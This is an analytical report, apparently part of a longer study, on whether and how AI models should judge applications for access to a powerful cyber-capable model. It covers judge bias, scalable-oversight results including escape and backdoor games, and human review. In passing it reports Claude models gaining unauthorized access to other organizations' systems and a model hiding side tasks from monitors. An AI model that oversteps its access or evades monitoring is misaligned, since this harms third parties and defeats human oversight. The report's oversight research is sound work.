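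A better version of the premise is that a weaker model can do less damage if it has such aims. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered that model its best aligned yet but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

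For Larch, the damage should be small whether or not the judging model is less capable than the governed model. A judging model that can only write a report can't misuse an exploit, and a person can check most of the report against its sources. Using a weaker judge would matter more if the developer let it grant access by itself.

The third premise is that an older model has a longer record, which is useful because some problems take a long time to discover. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A developer that had approved that model as a judge in February would not have known about this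 incident.

For Larch's application, though, the model's record of judging small testing firms matters most, and no model has much of a record there. The developer can also create part of that record quickly by running a new model on old application files, although this won't show what the refused applicants would have done. A long record also helps attackers, because they have had more time to learn what works on an old public model.

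The last premise is that a weaker judge doesn't rule on access to itself or its copies. No published test seems to have measured whether a model is more likely to approve requests for access to itself. The nearest evidence comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, in which researchers told models which model they were, sometimes falsely, then asked them to evaluate job candidates, a security product and a medical chatbot.

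GPT-4o rated the security product 5.74 out of 7 when GPT powered it and 5.62 when Gemini did. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. Across all evaluations, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9 per cent.

The job candidates differed in which AI model they praised, so an applicant for access might gain slightly by praising the governed model. If Larch's application said that Claude was far better than its competitors, a judge that identified itself as Claude might rate the firm a little higher. However, the models tested were older, and the differences were usually less than a quarter of a point.

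Choosing a weaker judge wouldn't necessarily avoid this bias. *Section 4b*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the smaller Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's more than Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview did. A developer could more simply hide both models' identities by calling the governed model "Model X" in Larch's file and leaving the judge's own name out of its instructions. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o showed no significant preference for its own name until researchers told it that it was GPT-4o.

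### When the judge prefers its own writing

A model can also favour its own prose without knowing who wrote it, and hiding names does much less to prevent this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. The bias was about 8 per cent smaller when the judges were shown who had written each answer, so hiding the names offered no protection.

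This matters for applications because many applicants write with AI. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common and had several models produce their own versions. When judging the résumés, the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The researchers' measure of this bias ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across the main models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

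Larger models were particularly biased against human writing, which is one reason to use a weaker judge. Preferences between different models' writing were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own résumés to those of Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own to other models'.

If Larch's testers draft in Georgian and have Claude write the English version, a judge built on Claude might favour them over a firm whose staff wrote every word. A dishonest applicant could exploit this by drafting with a model from the judge's developer. Replacing Mythos with an older Claude might not help much, because the preference can extend to related models. In a test of models that judge descriptions of images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference within the family in nine of twelve comparisons between different Qwen-based models.

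Two simple changes reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 per cent in the résumé experiments. Xu and colleagues either told the judge to ignore where a résumé came from or combined its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text. Short factual fields in access requests should also help, because they leave less prose for a model to prefer.

### The case for a more capable judge

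A weaker judge may not understand what the governed model makes possible. Suppose Larch asks to use Mythos to look for ways of combining several minor flaws in a bank's network. A judge whose knowledge of AI comes from older models might treat this as routine work with a slightly faster tool. But if Mythos can turn those flaws into a working attack in an afternoon, the judge should rate the severity higher, and the developer should be more concerned about who at Larch holds the account. A judge that doesn't understand penetration testing could also make the opposite error and treat an ordinary request as an attack.

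Weaker models may also be easier to mislead. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of correct beliefs. For the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5 per cent of changes in belief occurred at the first persuasive message. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision-makers, cites earlier work in which larger models and those that reason before answering were harder to persuade.

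In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), however, larger size didn't reliably protect the 14 judges from persuasion. Persuasive wording raised GPT-4o's scores more than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. This test resembles an access request more than a long argument does, because the persuasion was part of the material under review. Training can matter more than size. After Huang and colleagues trained models on persuasive attacks, GPT-4o mini resisted 98.6 per cent of the time and Mistral 7B's resistance rose from 35.7 to 79.3 per cent, but the Llama models remained easy to persuade. A developer that wants a small judge should therefore test the exact model on misleading applications.

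Applicants can also use models stronger than the judge to write their applications. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so Larch could get help from a model as capable as the one it wants access to. Such a model can remove contradictions from a false story and anticipate the reviewer's questions, but it can't make the bank confirm a test that never happened. The danger is therefore greatest in Larch's description of its future work, because even a more capable judge would have no record to check it against.

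### What tests of weak judges found

Researchers have studied weak judges mainly because people may one day need to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a field called scalable oversight. In an early large study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had models as weak as Gemma 7B judge arguments from the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges chose between two answers to each question, on nine tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics and logic.

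In a consultancy, a single strong model argued for an answer and the judge could question it. In a debate, two strong models argued for opposite answers. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant could choose its own answer, it chose correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether or not it was right, so they did well on those questions and badly on the rest.

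For questions about an article, giving the judge the article worked best, even for the weakest judge. It worked better than having a more capable model tell the judge about the article.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the size of the gap matters. They had models compete as overseers and as opponents trying to defeat oversight, and gave each an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of G at a particular game and its opponent has a rating of H, then

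P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of success, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance. But a model 400 points behind in general ability may be much closer to its opponent at one game than at another. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that each oversee a slightly stronger one.

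| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success fell further against stronger opponents. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing because each faced an equally capable opponent. In the code game, more capable attackers did better, mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. They were no better at hiding the fault in a program that worked. If the same were true of access requests, a stronger writing model would help an applicant mainly by producing a complete and consistent file. Carelessness would still become a less useful warning sign.

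### Why an applicant is different

In all these experiments, the judge faced a stronger model. A judge of access requests faces a person or a firm that may have a stronger model's help. The governed model isn't involved, so its ability doesn't determine how hard the application is to judge. If Larch applied for Mythos with help from another company's best model, the relevant gap in ability would be between the judge and that other model, and choosing a judge weaker than Mythos would not control that gap.

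The applicant also resembles a consultant more than a debater, because nobody argues the other side. This is a concern because weak judges often believed a mistaken consultant. But a developer can check Larch's certificates and call the bank, which the judges in these experiments couldn't do. The experiments also used questions with known answers, and a judge that can tell which side of a debate is right about a logic puzzle may still be unable to predict what Larch's employees will do next spring.

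The percentages in the table therefore shouldn't serve as estimates of how often a judging model would be fooled. The finding that direct evidence helped even weak judges carries over better. Requiring the judge to be less capable than the governed model isn't useful in itself. The developer should want a judge that it has cleared and tested on realistic applications, and that doesn't know it is deciding about itself. Among models that meet those conditions, greater ability is usually an advantage.

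### A weaker judge with better information

If the strongest suitable judge still has too little information about the governed model, the developer could give it a short written account of which tasks the model completes, how often it succeeds and how much expertise the user needs. For Larch's request, the account should cover how reliably the model turns a reported flaw into a working exploit. People should write it from test results, because an account from the governed model would bring back the problem of relying on a model to assess itself.

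*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) supports this approach. Its judges had to decide whether a source supported each claim. When they couldn't see the source, using a more capable judge changed balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) by at most 0.022 on 1,100 claims. In a related test, giving the judge the article cut its false-positive rate from 80 to 31 per cent. The judges were fairly similar in ability, so a much stronger one might have done better without the source. The test on buyers of synthetic DNA also supports the approach, since the same model ranked first with specialized search tools and last without them.

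A judge may ignore the account, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that conflicted with what they had learned in training and told them to grade by the reference, but even strong judges often didn't. An older model could have learned from thousands of articles that AI can't build a certain kind of exploit, and keep rating requests on that basis after reading that Mythos can. The developer can check for this by submitting Larch's file twice with different accounts of the model's abilities. If the severity rating doesn't change, the judge probably isn't using the account.

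### A stronger model that gathers the facts

A developer could instead have a stronger model search for evidence and a weaker one make the judgement. This uses the stronger model where its ability helps most, and the weaker judge never has to read the applicant's prose. But the stronger model then acts as a consultant. In a review of earlier research, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. If the stronger model confused Larch with a respected firm of the same name, the weaker one would judge Larch using a well-organized report about the wrong company.

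Adding a critic can help a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, with or without a critic, a second copy of the model that could agree or object. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

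| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairs that improved, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic was better than the judge at recognizing mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing mistakes, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique produced no measurable improvement.

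These conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but they are based on only five pairs and on tasks with answers that a program could verify. For Larch, a critic could look for a mismatched address in the company register or an expired certificate, and the judge could open the page to check. The judge couldn't check an objection that Larch might be lying about its plans in the same way. The developer should therefore require the critic to cite a source for every factual objection. The developer should also avoid using the governed model as critic or judge, at least until it has cleared that model.

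### Judges from different developers

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, so copies of one model add very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that increasing a panel of Qwen3-1.7B judges from one to five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

Models from different companies also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, where 0 would mean that one judge's errors had no connection with another's. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

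n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Judges on the panel | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| Any number | Never more than 4.8 |

The most accurate judges shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two earlier studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. The first also found that sharing a developer or base architecture increased the overlap. A weaker model from another company might therefore add more to a panel than a second excellent one, if the weaker model is accurate enough to be worth consulting.

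The gain in accuracy from passing some cases from one kind of judge to another can be small. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a system that did this was 80.0 per cent accurate on a set of health questions, compared with 78.5 per cent for the best single judge.

For access requests, a second judge can still be worthwhile. Suppose each of two judges misses 10 per cent of future misusers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest applicants, and the developer refuses anyone whom either judge flags. If the judges' errors were independent, both would miss 1 per cent of misusers. With a correlation of 0.21, they would both miss

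0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 2.9 per cent.

Among 1,000 applicants, including 10 misusers, the second judge would reduce the expected number of false approvals from 1 to about 0.3. If errors about honest applicants have the same correlation, it would also raise the expected number of false denials from about 50 to 87. Using the second judge is worthwhile if a false approval is more than about 52 times as harmful as a false denial. The correlation comes from other judging tasks, so the developer would have to measure it on application files.

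A judging model run by another company would also have to read Larch's file, which includes a confidential report on a bank's weaknesses and perhaps the name of a public agency. Larch might reasonably object to the developer sending this information to a competitor. The developer could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, or give the outside model only the checked facts.

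## How the model's judgement should enter the final decision

Any judging model will make mistakes about some firms. How much harm those mistakes do depends on how the developer uses the model's output, which could be a file of evidence, a recommendation or the final decision.

### Four ways to divide the work

| The model's job | Errors a human can still catch | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
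| Gathers evidence | Sources that don't support a claim, obvious gaps | Facts the search missed, true facts about the wrong firm |
| Recommends a decision | The same errors, if the reviewer checks the evidence | Plausible verdicts that the reviewer accepts unchecked |
| Decides easy cases and defers the rest | Errors in the deferred cases | Confident mistakes about cases that only look easy |
| Decides everything | False denials that applicants appeal, misuse that monitoring detects | Undetected misuse, false denials that nobody appeals |

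Acelas and colleagues tested models only on gathering evidence, and they would leave decisions to people until there are stronger guarantees of the models' performance. They also want future standards to specify acceptable rates of both kinds of error, which a company could then test its process against.

Even if the model gives no verdict, the reviewer depends on it for facts. In one study, a person took 15.6 minutes on average to do the whole check, but only 72 seconds to read the model's report and decide, which is too little time to repeat the search. Someone reading a report on the fake PathoSense Labs would find accurate facts about the real Belgian company, and might notice the mix-up only by comparing the two web addresses. A good report would show the applicant's details beside those in each source.

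Letting the model decide easy cases by itself saves staff work, but makes them less likely to catch its confident mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants would misuse their access, and the model approves 700 applicants by itself, including 3 of those 10. If staff check a random tenth of these approvals, they have about a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 3, and they would still have to recognize that applicant as a risk.

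Defining easy cases by how much harm a mistake would do is safer than defining them by how confident the model is. Software can return Larch's form if the registration number is missing. It could perhaps also approve Defense Access for a firm whose claims all match official records, since that tier doesn't include exploit development. A person should decide on Red Team Access and look at refusals in every tier, because refusals are where stereotyping would do harm.

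If the model decides every request, the developer learns about its mistakes only from monitoring and appeals. Honest firms may appeal against a refusal, but only monitoring can reveal a false approval, because nobody appeals against one. No published test comes close to justifying this arrangement for requests that involve writing exploits.

### Whether reviewers correct the model or follow it

A reviewer adds protection only by disagreeing with the model when it is wrong. Suppose the model would approve 10 per cent of future misusers, and a reviewer working alone would approve 20 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, 2 per cent would get past both. But if the reviewer accepts four in five of the model's approvals without checking, the share rises to

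0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 8.4 per cent,

which is little better than the model alone.

Participants in the phone-permission study often deferred to GPT-4o after reading its reasons, but that result doesn't show how often people would follow a plainly wrong verdict.

One precaution is to have the reviewer read the checked facts and record a provisional decision, with a reason, before seeing the model's risk score and recommendation. If the provisional decision and the recommendation differ, a second person looks at the file. This takes longer, but it gives the developer a record of how often the model changes a reviewer's mind and in which direction. Nobody appears to have tested this order on access requests, and it can't help when the facts are wrong.

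### Research grants at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity based in Barcelona, has used a recommending system on real applications. The Foundation receives 500 to 700 biomedical research proposals each year and sends them to about 200 outside reviewers. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for the Foundation and its suppliers, describe in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* how it tried to remove weak proposals before outside review.

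Three small language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each place a new proposal in a top, middle or bottom class. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three place it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then read the flagged proposal, knowing why they have received it. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to full review.

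In 2022 the Foundation ran the system alongside its normal process without acting on the output, so every proposal still got a full review. In 2023 it made the system part of the actual review process.

| | 2022, silent | 2023, live |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by the human reviewers | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86, on paper only | 63 |
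| Rescued proposals that won funding | 0 | 0 |
| Removed proposals that would have won funding | 1 | Unknown |

The reviewers overturned 26 per cent of the software's flags in the first year and 36 per cent in the second, so they weren't simply approving them all. But none of the 65 proposals whose flags they overturned won a grant. One flagged proposal did win a grant, and both reviewers had agreed to remove it.

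Deference may explain that mistake. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that reviewers can agree with the algorithm to avoid justifying a judgement of their own. However, the reviewers also rejected a future winner among 13 unflagged proposals that the Foundation had mixed in. Both winners were unlike the projects that usually succeed, so reviewers and models may both have been biased against unusual work. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

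About 5 per cent of applicants usually got a grant, so the one lost winner would be one of only about 27. Winning is also an imperfect measure of quality. In the 2020 round, proposals moved an average of nearly four places out of twelve between the written reviews and the final interviews.

The reviewers suggested that the Foundation stop telling them which proposals were candidates for removal. The Foundation replied that they would then have to review every proposal in full. It wants them instead to remember that keeping a weak proposal wastes some reviewers' time, while removing a good one ends its chances.

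For access requests, a false approval often does more harm than a false refusal. The Foundation can let its models pass weak proposals because about 200 experts will read them next, but nobody reads Larch's file again after a false approval. Human reviewers therefore need to check the model's approvals at least as carefully as its refusals. The Foundation's models also judged scientific promise, so their error rates don't measure how well a model predicts misuse.

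When Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote, applicants could not contest the Foundation's removal of their proposals, or revise and resubmit them. They call this their major concern, partly because the human check is superficial. The system can show which sections lowered a proposal's score, but they don't think its explanations are good enough yet to give applicants meaningful feedback.

An access programme should allow appeals from the start. Someone who hasn't seen the risk score or the first verdict should decide each appeal, and the programme should tell the applicant which fact was missing or contradicted so that they can respond. A right to reapply after seven days isn't a substitute, because the same model may repeat its mistake on the same file.

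### What EU law says

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, it applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or other significant effects on that person.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's ability to repay. The court held that SCHUFA was making such a decision if the bank using the score drew strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning: a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case, so treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law's protection.

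*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

A developer whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score could face a similar argument, even if a person signs each refusal. A record of reviewers overturning the model, like the Foundation's, would help to show that their review is real. But the ruling doesn't settle how the law applies to access requests. SCHUFA produced the score and a separate company, the bank, made the decision, while a developer would usually do both itself. Being refused access to an AI model may also be less significant than being refused a loan. The GDPR protects people rather than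 companies, so it matters more for an individual applicant like van de Meer than for Larch, although a score for one of Larch's testers would concern a person.

The EU AI Act is a separate law that puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Acelas and colleagues argue that DNA screening with human review isn't high-risk, because the Act's Annex III doesn't list supplying DNA and because a human makes the final decision. They consider either reason sufficient on its own.

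Adding human review probably doesn't keep a system from being classified as high-risk, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on what the system is for. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents or returning incomplete forms. A system that scores applicants or recommends a decision on a particular case doesn't qualify for the exemption, and neither does any system that profiles individuals.

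Their argument about Annex III is much stronger. Its list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and includes neither selling DNA nor granting access to AI models. The list does cover some work for law enforcement, but the European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system isn't high-risk on that ground. For the same reason, a model that judges access requests probably wouldn't be high-risk either. That could change if a public authority delegated the screening to the developer or asked the developer for help in specific cases.

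The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but left the exemption for minor tasks unchanged. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

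### Testing the model before relying on it

A developer can begin with a silent run, as the Foundation did, in which the model assesses real applications while reviewers decide without seeing its output. This shows how often the model and reviewers agree, which documents the model misses and how often it refuses to answer. Acelas and colleagues recommend comparing AI-assisted screening with trained screeners on a company's own customers before deploying it.

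A silent run becomes ethically difficult when the model flags something serious that the reviewers missed. Acting on the warning spoils the comparison between the model and the reviewers, but ignoring it could give a dangerous applicant access. The developer should decide beforehand which warnings staff must act on, and should tell applicants that it will use a model to assess their files.

Planted applications have known answers, so the developer can use them to measure real errors. It could invent an impostor with a copied website, or a firm with a forged certificate, and reuse the same files for paired tests. If the process catches all of 59 randomly chosen fakes, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the process misses fewer than 5 per cent of fakes of that kind, but the test doesn't measure how well it catches tricks the developer didn't think of.

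The developer can also use planted files to measure how much reviewers defer to the model. Half the reviewers get a fake application with a mistaken recommendation to approve it, and the other half get the same file without a recommendation. If 50 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second approve it, the recommendation has added about 30 percentage points to the error rate. Reviewers should know that the developer runs such tests, but not which files are fake. The fakes shouldn't use real people's identities, delay honest applicants or lead staff to ask a real bank for a reference.

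Tracking approved users lets the developer measure only the misuse it detects. It can also reveal earlier signs of trouble, such as work outside the approved uses, which should be more common than serious attacks and so easier to count. But it also subjects honest users to surveillance. Larch's conversations with the model could expose weaknesses in its clients' systems, so the developer should limit who reads them and how long it keeps them.

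None of these methods shows what refused applicants would have done. To find out, the developer could choose some borderline requests at random and grant those applicants limited access, with few users, a short period and close human review. Random selection can also be a fair way to allocate limited places. Some of the Foundation's reviewers proposed a lottery among proposals that passed the initial screening, but the Foundation feared that it would fund weak projects.

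The results would be modest. If a developer admitted 40 of 200 borderline applicants and found no misuse, the true rate among the 200 could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Someone planning misuse who knows about the monitoring might also behave well until it ends.

The people who would suffer from misuse haven't agreed to take part in this experiment, so the developer should run it only where the worst likely outcome is tolerable. The developer could reasonably let one named tester at Larch get help writing exploits for three months, working only on the firm's own systems. An applicant who wants help with attacks on power grids shouldn't get a trial, because a single misuse could do far more harm than the information from the trial is worth.
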